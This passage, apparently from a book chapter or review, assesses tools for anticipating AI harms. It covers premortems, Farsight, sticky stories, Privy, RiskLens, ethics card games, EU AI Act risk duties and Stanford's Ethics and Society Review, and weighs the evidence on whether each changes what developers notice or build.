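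There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The 2009 study had no comparison hospitals, so part of the drop may have come from other improvements during the period, or from staff taking more care because researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals also started with fewer deaths, which left less room to improve. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape wrote that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but a nurse can tick "team introduced themselves" even if nobody did. The eight hospitals in 2009 had volunteered and had local leaders to introduce the checklist, while many in Ontario had been ordered to use it.

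The Ontario result suggests that a company shouldn't judge its impact assessments by counting completed forms. If 99% of teams submit one, the company knows only that they filed a document. It would learn more by checking whether tenants who are refused get reasons, just as Haynes and colleagues, rather than relying on ticked boxes, checked whether surgical teams carried out basic safety measures.

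Surgery also suits checklists better than AI development does. Everyone agrees beforehand that the surgical team should operate on the right patient, but a team with a new chatbot may not know which harms to look for, and its members may disagree about what counts as fair. Madaio and colleagues suggest that structural engineering is a better model, because engineers there use checklists to make sure the people involved have met and discussed the risks. They also note that few studies have examined whether those checklists work.

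### When the law requires foresight

The EU's AI Act blurs the distinction between compliance checklists and impact assessments because it makes anticipating a system's effects a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. A private landlord's complaints tool is not obviously on the list, so its makers may have no legal duty to anticipate its effects.

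Article 9 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or put it on the market under their own name. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. They must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, take measures against all these risks, and continue this process throughout the system's life. Each provider has to write its own list of risks to meet this duty. A company that makes loan scores could begin its list with a consequence scan.

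However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A consequence scan also includes effects that the team can only influence or monitor. For example, the loan company might foresee that local banks will stop employing people who can judge an unusual application. Although this would be a consequence of the product, the company could leave it out of the legal file by arguing that no change to the score would prevent it.

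Article 27 covers certain deployers (organisations that use a system), including public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people's fundamental rights, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify a public authority of the results.

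Under this division, the people who know whom a system will affect work for a different company from the people who can change it. A bank may know that many of its applicants arrived in the country recently and have short credit histories. By the time its staff write this down for Article 27, the provider has already built the model. The bank can then only refuse to buy the score, add a human check or ask for a new version. A sensible provider would ask a few banks for this information while still working on its Article 9 risk management.

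Neither duty applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that the Omnibus mainly gave Brussels more time.

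One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The authorities will presume that a system which conforms to the standards meets the corresponding legal requirements. Companies will like the certainty, but this presumption may also turn an open duty to foresee risks back into a list of items that somebody else wrote.

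The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" also gives providers mixed incentives. A long, honest record helps a provider show that it took the duty seriously. But if the provider wrote "applicants with short histories may be refused unfairly" and did nothing, it can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell the team to keep speculation out of its notes. It would be better to record a decision and a reason beside each risk, including risks the provider chose to accept, though that takes more work and some courage.

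### A toolkit for compliance and reflection

In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) present the High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit (HEAT), which is meant to help providers combine their legal duties under the Act with open discussion. They criticise checklists for presenting ethics as tasks that teams complete in a set order, and arrange HEAT as seven "spaces" that different team members revisit throughout the project. The spaces cover the business and its principles, risks and mitigations, stakeholders, design for users, data, the model, and care after launch.

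In the opening space, the team has to define its problem and justify using AI to solve it. The makers of the complaints tool might find that tenants wait three weeks for an answer because the company employs two plumbers for nine thousand tenants. A tool that writes replies in ten seconds would speed up the letters but not the repairs. Recognizing this could save the company a lot of money, but neither Article 9 nor the Moral-IT board leads a team directly to this conclusion.

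HEAT also goes further than the Act does on accessibility, the environment and consulting marginalised groups. Hollanek and colleagues say producers are required to assess effects on fundamental rights, although Article 27 puts that duty on deployers. A provider might want to do an assessment anyway, since its customers will need much of the same information.

The HEAT toolkit came from a partnership between British academics and an Italian AI company. Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues explain in *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) that, in the company's experience, compliance experts write checklists in language other departments can't interpret, and teams then bypass or underestimate important decisions. The partners met online every week and held two two-day design sessions in person. They chose product managers as the main users because they work with every part of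 a project and can assign tasks to the right people. Teams use HEAT as a web application and can download their answers as a PDF to document the process and share it inside and outside the company.

The PDF is convenient, but it has the same drawback as ECCOLA's paper trail, because a product manager who expects a regulator to see it may leave out the plumbers. The company could hold the discussion first and write the official record afterwards, but that record would probably be more flattering. Hollanek and colleagues leave user testing to other publications, so their account explains what HEAT is meant to do but provides no evidence that teams using it make different decisions.

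In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI and found that companies increasingly use toolkits, guidelines and similar aids. They urge regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance. An inspector could apply this advice to a HEAT file without reading all seven spaces. They could choose one serious risk, ask to see the backlog item that dealt with it, and try the product to check that the change is there.

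## Do structured prompts help developers notice more?

A harm gets into the backlog or an inspector's file only after somebody has thought of it. Anticipatory exercises therefore work only if a team can foresee a useful part of what its product will do, and if a structured exercise helps it foresee more than it would have otherwise. Researchers have mostly tested the second condition, because they can count in an afternoon how many harms people write down. To find out whether those harms occur, they would have to wait until people had used the product for a while.

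### Imagining that the failure has already happened

One of the easiest prompts to use is the premortem, which changes the tense of the question. Instead of asking what might go wrong, the makers of the tenants' complaints tool assume that the project has already failed and write down why: "It is next December, and the housing company has switched the tool off. What happened?" Psychologists call this prospective hindsight.

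Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) recommends premortems partly because people are reluctant to voice doubts while a team is planning. In a premortem, the team imagines that the project has failed and explains why, so an engineer can raise a doubt that might otherwise sound disloyal. This is a reason to expect people to voice more concerns, but it doesn't show that they notice more problems.

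Klein's evidence on noticing was a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that it found prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Many people have repeated this figure, but Klein's description overstates the result. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence for the method, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the study doesn't support the word "correctly".

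The effect comes from treating the event as certain, so a facilitator who wants to use it should say that the failure definitely happened. Consequence scanning's first question, about a product's intended and unintended consequences, doesn't present a failure as certain, although a team could easily reword it. Judgment Call comes closer because its players review a product that has already helped or harmed somebody.

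### Prompts written by software

A premortem draws only on what the team already knows. Researchers have since built software that suggests possible harms as well as asking about them. An early example is AHA!, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues presented in 2023. As Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) explain in *RiskLens*, a developer describes a planned system and a language model writes examples of how its failures could harm particular stakeholders. For the complaints tool, it might describe how a wrong refusal would affect a tenant, a carer and a plumber. But a good list of generated harms does not show that developers will think of more harms themselves.

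*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly with software that works beside the window where a developer writes a prompt, the instructions for a language model. If the developer types "draft a polite reply to this tenant", a symbol warns of possible harm, and a sidebar shows news about similar AI failures and a generated list of uses, including high-stakes uses and misuses. The full version also has a tree that branches from uses to stakeholders to harms, where the developer can add, edit or delete items. A smaller version, Farsight Lite, has no tree.

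The study had 42 participants, all Google staff with experience of writing prompts, and each worked alone. They first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then had up to 25 minutes to consider a classifier for toxic text using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling questions with a list of 20 types of harm. Fourteen people used each tool. Finally, they had ten minutes to list the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

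The people who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms on the final task than on the first. Those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. This is some of the best evidence that prompting works, because participants listed the extra harms after the software had closed. Practice alone can't explain the gain, since the people with the written guide had practised too.

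The result is less encouraging for structured prompts in general. The written guide gave participants questions, stakeholders and categories, but it did not raise the number of harms they listed at all. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have tired people, because three participants listed noticeably fewer harms after using it. The guide did change how some participants thought, for example by making them consider more people who don't use the product. If the result on harm counts carries over to workshops, concrete examples help a team more than a longer set of headings.

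Farsight also changed how participants looked for harms. At first, most started from the software's faults, such as a wrong summary. Later, more started from a person and a situation, such as a student who uses the summariser for homework. One participant had moved from "protecting the AI company" to considering the people who use the product. However, Farsight lists harms separately for each stakeholder, which may explain part of the higher count. Its users may have learned to record one wrong summary as separate harms to a student, a teacher and a parent.

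Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, judged how likely and how severe the harms were, without knowing which tool each participant had used. The average ratings did not change significantly after any of the tools. This could mean that the extra harms were as likely and as severe as the rest, but the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this inconsistent, the researchers could easily have missed a real improvement or decline.

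*BLIP* describes a catalogue of undesirable consequences drawn from published articles rather than invented. A language model finds the consequences in technology magazines such as WIRED, summarises them and sorts them by the part of life they affect, using categories adapted from The Tarot Cards of Tech. The catalogue held about 5,700 summaries at publication. In the first study, nine researchers used it to add an average of 7.00 consequences to those they could list from memory and an online search. In the second, six researchers used it to look for consequences relevant to their own projects. All six found several, taking less than 15 minutes on average.

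Seven is a large number, but the participants had the catalogue open while they added to their lists, so the result shows that the catalogue contains things people don't think of. It is weaker evidence that they will think of more next time. Because the catalogue consists of magazine articles, it mainly covers harms that journalists write about. A team could find many articles about biased face recognition but none about a landlord whose staff no longer notice damp.

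### Developers who ignore the templates

People who volunteer for a study of AI harms probably care about them already. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, suspected that this was true of participants in earlier tests. They wanted to reach non-champions, the developers with no prior motivation or formal role in responsible AI (RAI) work.

The researchers' interest came from fieldwork at a technology organisation in 2023. They sat in on three meetings of its governance team, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They also interviewed five people and talked informally with two developers. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but found that its data scientists mostly ignored these documents.

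One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. Another team completed the templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate reply was that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". This happened even though the governance team had provided training, instructions and personal coaching. Nahar and colleagues think that news coverage had taught people to associate responsible AI with race and gender, and that they stopped thinking about it when a project involved neither. The study covers one organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record. But a better template would probably not have helped these data scientists much, because they weren't reading the existing one.

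The researchers proposed the "sticky story", a short account of harm from the developer's own system that is concrete, severe, surprising and relevant. They also wanted the stories to vary. In their example, David is the only employee who uses a building's accessible lift. A maintenance model learns that the lift is rarely used and postpones its repairs, and David is trapped for hours during the annual shareholder meeting.

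An ordinary story about the complaints tool might be that tenants with limited English get worse replies. A sticky one might follow a tenant called Marta, who reports a bulge in her ceiling. The tool mistakes this for a decorating request and refuses it three times before the ceiling falls on her kitchen table.

A developer enters a description of the system, its purpose and an example of its use. The software then produces the stories in eight steps:

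1. It starts from kinds of harm that the researchers chose in advance, such as unequal access to opportunities.
2. A language model lists stakeholders, including some whom developers would probably overlook.
3. The model gives each stakeholder possible characteristics, such as age and ethnicity.
4. It writes a story for every combination of harm and stakeholder, a method inspired by AHA!.
5. It writes new stories, with the earlier ones as examples of what to avoid, so that the results are less predictable.
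6. The software sorts the stories into ten groups by similarity and takes a sample from the five smallest groups, where the unusual stories are most likely to be.
7. One model makes the stories more concrete and severe, while another checks them and can send them back up to three times.
8. A model chooses the two stories with the most severe harm.

Nahar and colleagues compared 120 of these sticky stories with 120 ordinary ones, which the same model wrote from a single instruction. Another run of the model judged 78% of the sticky stories surprising, compared with 35% of the ordinary ones, and 89% relevant, compared with 98%.

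To find non-champions for the main study, the researchers advertised it as a study of machine learning evaluation and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. Five of the 29 practitioners with usable results still turned out to be champions. Each person analysed a project of their own in two tasks based on Microsoft's template. One task was about how a system allocates resources and opportunities, and the other was about stereotyping and demeaning or erasing people. Everyone did the first task without stories and the second with either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones.

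| Average per person | Group with ordinary stories | Group with sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The task without stories always came first, so the rise from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes mixes the effect of the stories with the effect of the order. By the second task, people may have understood better what to do, or they may have been tired. It is safer to compare the two groups on the second task, where the people with sticky stories spent twice as long, listed one more harm and found about one more new category. The figure of ten times more time in the paper's introduction compares percentage increases, not minutes.

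Reading probably accounts for little of the extra time. Both kinds of story were about 175 words long, so two take perhaps two minutes to read. Participants could ask for up to three more, and one person spent 31 minutes going through five. In the recordings, people with sticky stories stopped to consider whether the harm could happen in their own system, while those with ordinary stories tended to skim. One person with ordinary stories asked whether they could just copy and paste the most relevant one.

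The stories could change a sceptic's mind. One participant, who worked on code generation, spent two minutes on the first task, recorded no harms and said they didn't really believe in responsible AI. They called a sticky story "very implausible", but then conceded that a model could work worse on code that isn't written in English, which they had previously thought of as an ordinary fault in a tool. The stories made no substantial difference to the few champions, who were already thinking hard.

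The study is stronger evidence about engagement than about foresight. A developer who reads a story about stereotyping and then lists a stereotyping harm has learned something, but the idea came from the story. Unlike Farsight's users, the developers did not do a third task unaided, so the study doesn't show whether they would have found other harms without the stories.

Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 participants to ask what they had done since. Nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, checking labels more strictly and updating terms and conditions. Of the three who had read ordinary stories, one expressed a vague intention, one had changed nothing, and one had plans and had told the company's responsible AI team about the study. Nahar and colleagues say nine replies are too few for statistical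 conclusions. People who had done nothing also had less reason to reply, and nobody checked whether the reported changes had been made.

Choosing stories for their severity can distort a team's priorities. A falling ceiling will get a bored data scientist's attention, but the most dramatic harm is often not the most likely one. A team that plans its next sprint around Marta's ceiling may neglect the two hundred tenants who wait an extra week for a plumber. The stories seem best for opening a session, with the team setting its priorities later by some other method.

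### When the software does the thinking

A developer can also produce a better list while thinking less. This concern came up in the evaluation of Privy, a tool that guides people without privacy expertise through a privacy impact assessment. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the tool with the same steps, one a worksheet and the other with added suggestions from a language model.

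Twelve practitioners used each version to assess an invented product, either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a feature that chooses who can see a social media post. They had 25 minutes to describe three privacy risks and 15 minutes to plan mitigations. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports on six-point scales without knowing which version each practitioner had used.

The experts rated the risks in the language-model reports higher than those in the worksheet reports, both for relevance (an average of 5.09 against 4.06) and for severity (5.46 against 4.49). They also thought the mitigations in the language-model reports addressed the risks better (4.37 against 3.35). Because every participant described three risks, the study measured the quality of the risks rather than their number, which few other studies do. But some participants accepted the model's wording unchanged,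 so the experts were partly grading the model. And since every participant used one version of Privy, the study can't show whether either version was better than working without the tool.

The practitioners were poor judges of their own work. They considered their mitigations effective for 78% of the risks, while the experts' average rating across both versions was 3.86, a little below "slightly agree". The practitioners also found the two versions equally easy to use, scoring each about 76 out of 100, so a usability survey alone would not have shown the difference that the experts saw.

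Several participants worried about how the suggestions affected their own thinking. One wrote down ideas before looking at any suggestions, to avoid creating "bias in my head". Another warned that a less experienced colleague might accept a suggestion just because it looked good. Lee and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making users rate each suggested risk before they could include it. For mitigations, the model generates questions but not answers. One participant wanted those questions hidden until users had written something themselves.

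The same participant doubted that a developer's report would reach the company's leaders, because sending it would mean admitting to having missed something. If this reluctance is common, developers may not report some of the additional problems that a tool helps them notice.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied teams instead of individuals. They held ten workshops with 54 people, and about half of the teams had an AI assistant. Some teams used a Futures Wheel, in which they write a product in the middle of a page, surround it with its consequences, then add the consequences of those. Others used an empathy map, which records what one stakeholder sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. The remaining teams had a blank canvas. The products were a chatbot for emotional support and a system for allocating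 kidneys.

Govers and colleagues saw a clear advantage for the structured methods over the blank canvas in the chatbot workshops, so they dropped the canvas when they moved on to the kidney system. This is close to a direct test of the second premise because it compared teams using different methods. However, the ten workshops covered ten combinations of product, method and AI assistance, so only one team tried each combination, and two unusually talkative people could have produced much of the difference.

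*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) adds a little support from a classroom study in which student teams each completed one of three existing assessment forms for a hypothetical video chatbot. It concludes only that such forms could help people imagine and mitigate harms.

Teams with the AI assistant produced 48% more "impacts" for the chatbot, but this total includes benefits and mitigations. Risks rose from 80 to 96, accounting for only 16 of the 79 extra items. For the kidney system, risks rose from 42 to 46. Independent raters found the AI-assisted risks for the chatbot somewhat more plausible but no more original, and saw little difference for the kidney system. Most ideas did not come directly from the assistant, and Govers and colleagues noticed that its risks mainly concerned what the model could get wrong. People contributed more of the risks that concerned society or took years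 to appear. For the complaints tool, such an assistant would probably suggest the risk of a mistranslated refusal before the risk that staff gradually lose the skill of reading complaints.

These teams also preferred to come up with their own ideas first, and used the assistant mainly when they were stuck or short of time. One participant admitted that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". In a consequence scan, the team could leave the assistant off for the first quiet round of notes, turn it on for the second, and close it well before the end, when people are most likely to accept whatever it suggests.

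### Checking predictions against events

A longer list of harms can be worse than a shorter one. Suppose a team without prompts lists ten harms, and four of them happen. With prompts, it lists twenty, and five happen. A researcher who counted the harms listed would report that the prompts doubled the team's foresight, but the team has foreseen only one more harm that happened, and it has ten more items to read, discuss and perhaps spend money on. The prompts may still be worthwhile if the fifth harm is serious.

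A tool that starts from real failures might produce fewer false alarms. RiskLens matches a product with past incidents from a collection of 2,034. It compares the text of their descriptions and eight features, such as the type of technology and its field of use. A match on type of technology counts more than twice as much as a match on how people interact with the product. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler program that compared only the texts chose a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user.

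In 246 such comparisons, GPT-4o chose the incident from RiskLens 86.2% of the time. Tang and colleagues had also used GPT-4o to label RiskLens's training examples, so its choices may have favored the system. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o in 86% of the 50 comparisons they reviewed, which makes this less worrying, but the checkers were two of the researchers.

The researchers also trained RiskLens on data up to October 2024 and tried it on 150 products from the following twenty months. GPT-4o again judged which incident looked more relevant, and it preferred RiskLens's recommendations 85.3% of the time. This didn't test whether RiskLens could predict incidents, because nobody checked whether the later products went on to cause anything similar.

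Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with AI experience, mostly students and researchers, to draw a plan for assessing a product's risks, explore RiskLens and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all eleven measures, including quality and confidence. However, the study had no comparison group or outside rating, and people usually think their work is better after spending an hour improving it. A more informative result is one participant's comment that their first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" and that the incident reports made it easier to defend. That could help an engineer in an argument with a product manager, but a prediction that is easier to defend can still be wrong.

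Another way to measure accuracy is to compare a machine's list with a human one. In *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems*, researchers used 12 of the ECCOLA cards to draw up ethical requirements for two applications. They did this in interviews of 30 to 40 minutes with someone who knew the application. A group of language models then wrote its own requirements. These covered seven of the eight human requirements for a system that detects fake reviews, but only seven of 13 for an app that translates sign language.

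For the sign-language app, however, the models also produced 12 relevant requirements that neither the interview nor a single language model had found. If the researchers judged relevance correctly, the human list left out nearly as many requirements as it contained. That makes it a doubtful standard for judging the models. It is also reason for caution about the first premise, since an expert missed that many even with a good deck of cards and half an hour.

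None of these studies follows a product after launch to compare what its developers predicted with what happened. The housing company could do this without much effort. It could put away the log from its consequence scan and, a year later, ask someone who wasn't at the session to compare it with complaints, appeals and incident reports. That person would count the predicted harms that occurred, the predicted harms that didn't, and the harms that the log missed.

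The comparison would have to treat successful mitigations separately. If the team predicts that tenants won't understand the refusals and rewrites the refusals, the harm may never happen, and the prediction will look like a false alarm because the team acted on it. Harms the team decided only to monitor would give a fairer test. Written records would also omit tenants who gave up after a refusal without complaining, so the reviewers should phone some of them.

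## Do the exercises change what is built?

Developers can notice a harm, and even object to it, without changing the product. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and kept pollution within the legal limit only during them. Software engineers objected to management but did not go to the authorities, as McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recount in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). By 2018 the company had paid $30 billion, and the extra pollution had caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. Those engineers would probably have learned little from a consequence scan.

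An anticipatory exercise can change a product only if team members can voice their concerns and someone with authority acts on them. Few researchers have tracked whether concerns raised in these exercises are acted on.

### Usability, efficacy and effectiveness

Suppose the housing company buys a deck of ethics cards for the team that makes its complaints tool. The deck is usable if the team understands the cards and gets through them in the hour it has. It has efficacy if it produces the intended result in ideal conditions. For example, a researcher might give twenty teams the same practice brief in a quiet room and find that teams with the deck add an appeal route to their designs more often than teams without it. The deck is effective if using it at the company changes the real complaints tool, even though the backlog is full and the manager has already promised a launch date.

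These definitions follow *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024). The paper points out that a laboratory test can be good evidence of usability, because a person working alone at a computer does much the same thing in the laboratory as in the office. The test is much weaker evidence of effectiveness, because it leaves out the colleagues and managers who decide what happens next.

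Making a tool easier to use can also make it less effective. Many responsible AI tools are meant to interrupt a team's usual way of working, which is seldom convenient. The complaints team, for example, would probably find a deck easiest to use if its cards covered only problems the team had already solved. In one evaluation that Berman and colleagues reviewed, an automated tool saved time compared with an interactive one, but its users might understand less because they explored less.

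### What researchers have measured

Berman and colleagues searched for responsible AI tools in late 2022 and found 243. They removed those that did not fit their definition or were no longer available, then chose 27 of the remaining 145 for variety. They read 37 publications about these tools to see how people had evaluated them. Most evaluations tested usability, usually with small groups and qualitative methods such as workshops and interviews.

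Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness. Two studied the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops. A third asserted that a workshop guide's effect on society came from its effectiveness in exploring ethical questions. The fourth noted only that usability measures capture part of what makes a project succeed.

The evaluations also tended to leave out the team. In one, participants played a team's decision-maker, but instead of working with a colleague they read a file of finished analysis alone. They therefore didn't have to respond to someone defending a feature after spending weeks on it.

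Berman and colleagues chose the tools for variety, so their counts don't give the share of all tools that haven't been tested for effectiveness. The tools included software and documentation templates as well as workshop methods. Some later studies, such as those of Farsight and the sticky stories, were better designed and had comparison groups, but their main results were still about what people wrote down.

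A newer and larger review by Deng and colleagues found a similar gap in 161 studies of industry practice. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two included controlled experiments. Interviews, surveys and workshops are good for learning what practitioners think and what gets in their way, but they rarely show whether a tool caused a change.

These studies also show that companies' use of toolkits has grown. In the earlier ones, many participants had never heard of the tools researchers showed them. In those since 2023, many were already using such tools and adapting them to their work. But more than 120 of the papers reported that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners said they had time for only superficial bias checks, and that leaders resisted when their work would delay a launch.

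Companies can adopt more tools while giving little support to the people who use them. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation adopts the expected reviews and documents without changing what it does. Legal scholars have described the same pattern in how personnel departments responded to anti-discrimination law, and later in privacy work. An increase in the number of companies with ethics toolkits is therefore weak evidence that products are improving.

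The figure of 120 papers also calls for caution, because the studies mostly asked practitioners, and people in many jobs would say that their work deserves more money. About four-fifths of the studies included participants from the United States, and most did not focus on generative AI. Still, so many studies over six years would probably not report the same problem if it were only the usual complaint about budgets.

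### A card game among colleagues

Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, studied what makes people feel able to criticise AI in front of their colleagues. They recruited 16 people from four existing teams, all of which had discussed AI ethics before:

- Five people from an American technology company worked on AI equipment that observes and helps factory workers.
- Three people from the same company gave ethical advice on its products.
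- Four people at a European streaming company built algorithmic features and checked them for ethical problems.
- Four activists campaigned about technology used in policing and prisons.

Each team played *What Could Go Wrong?*, a game modelled on party games such as Apples to Apples. A round begins with a random Prompt card naming an automated technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Every player except the Card Czar then puts down a Response card, such as "blind user", "random crashes" or "locusts". The Czar leads a discussion of what could go wrong, using one or all of the responses. With "blind user", for example, the group might ask how a customer who cannot see the delivery robot would find it. When the group is ready to move on, the Czar picks the winning combination.

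The teams played for an hour and a half and completed between three and eight rounds. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed all but one of the players individually, for 34 minutes on average, mainly to compare the game with the teams' ordinary discussions at work.

At work, people often limited criticism by calling it out of scope, which let them end a discussion without having to say that the concern was wrong. One participant described a large meeting where somebody raised the effect of language models on the climate. The response was roughly that the company had told them to use language models, so they would. Other participants said that engineers dismissed harms as "edge cases", or that discussions moved quickly to a technical fix.

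The company teams generally felt able to influence how to build a system, but not whether to build it. The complaints team might spend half an hour on the wording of a refusal, then decide that it is out of scope to discuss whether the tool should refuse repairs at all. One participant did say that an ethical problem could become a "product question" if it was big enough. An engineer who dislikes the automatic refusals may therefore get further by warning that the company will lose the client than by saying the refusals are unfair.

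Rank also affected what people said. One participant felt freer in the game because "your boss isn't here", and another because nothing they said would affect next month's pay. A woman without an engineering background said she would doubt herself if an engineer with twenty years at the company seemed wrong. Another woman had been told she was too negative, and now saved her disagreements for the subjects she cared about most.

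One team played with its manager, and its members said they spoke freely. This may well be true, since they worked in ethics and were used to such discussions. But the team had only three members, and employees that easy to identify have good reason to be polite about their manager, even in a private interview.

The game helped people speak because it was about imaginary products. The random cards took players away from their usual subjects, and nobody had to defend their own work. One participant had noticed in earlier ethics training that people became defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects. The discussion is safe because nobody has to act on it afterwards, so Widder and colleagues think games are unlikely to change products directly.

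They see more value in the game as a way to find allies. During one session, a player revealed that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. His teammates often discussed safety with him but had not known this. A player at the streaming company said the game had helped her see "who my allies are in this fight". If three members of the complaints team learn that they all dislike the automatic refusals, they can raise the matter together, and a manager will find it harder to dismiss as one person's bad mood.

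This is plausible, but the researchers did not check later whether the allies did anything. Their doubt about direct change also rests on what participants said, since the researchers tracked no products after the game. One of them, Nikolas Martelaro, helped create *What Could Go Wrong?*, which makes their modest conclusion more believable.

In consequence scanning, the team discusses its own product, so a concern can become a task the same day, but people have more reason to be careful about what they say. A facilitator could start with twenty minutes on an imaginary landlord's tool and then turn to the team's own product. The team might keep some of its frankness, although the participant who described the ethics training would probably doubt it.

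### Would developers decide differently?

McNamara and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on decision-making in which they asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and saw a short version of the code.

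Everyone then considered 11 brief dilemmas, seven of which came from questions that developers had posted online. For each, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to any answer among students or professionals. Judging by the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals with the code would write software to evade a test in a dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen case, compared with 21 of the 56 without it.

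However, the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general appeal to behave well, which seems to be very little.

Knowing a real story may have mattered more. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would write the software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. Knowledge of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, so the students who mentioned it may have differed in other ways, such as being more interested in the ethics of their profession. But the result fits the evidence that developers engage more with a vivid story than with a general instruction.

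The experiment recruited the right kind of people, but its conditions were very unlike those of a product team. Each participant answered a questionnaire alone, for an imaginary employer and with no deadline. McNamara and colleagues measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. They also tested a code of ethics, which is a document to consult, whereas teams use ethics cards to hold a discussion. The result therefore doesn't show that cards fail, but it is a reason to doubt that printing a principle on a card will change a decision.

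### Holding the money until the team answers

In a setting closer to real work, Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers to consider the effects of an AI project before they receive a grant from one of the university's institutes (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, *ESR*, 2021). Applicants write a statement, often about a page long, that names risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also explain which design decisions will reduce those risks.

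The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics from different fields then read each proposal and its statement. They can approve it, ask for changes or request a meeting. In rare cases they can recommend rejection, but the institute makes the final decision. The institute releases the money only after the researchers finish the process.

In its first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. The panel also raised at least one new ethical issue in 26 of the 35 small projects.

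Some of the resulting commitments were specific. When the panel asked whether schools might use a large project's AI tutors to replace teachers, the researchers committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. The commitment was weaker for a project on detecting stress at work, which oppressive employers might misuse. Those researchers promised to explain the importance of their privacy protections in every paper they published, which might influence other researchers but would not stop an employer from misusing the technology.

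In a survey afterwards, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. The interviews give a better idea of what this meant:

| What the 16 interviewed researchers said | Number |
|---|---|
| They could name a specific change | 4 |
| They expected an influence, but it was too early to name one | 6 |
| The review led to no change | 5 |
| It could have led to a change, but they had already collected the data | 1 |

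Two of the four changes were large, and one project planned to make privacy its main research question. The researcher who had already collected the data faced a small version of the Collingridge dilemma.

Four specific changes among 16 people are encouraging but far from conclusive. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and there was no comparison group. A few participants had chosen this grant because of the ethics review, and a third of the surveyed projects did not respond. However, the organisers had people from outside the review and the funding programme conduct the interviews.

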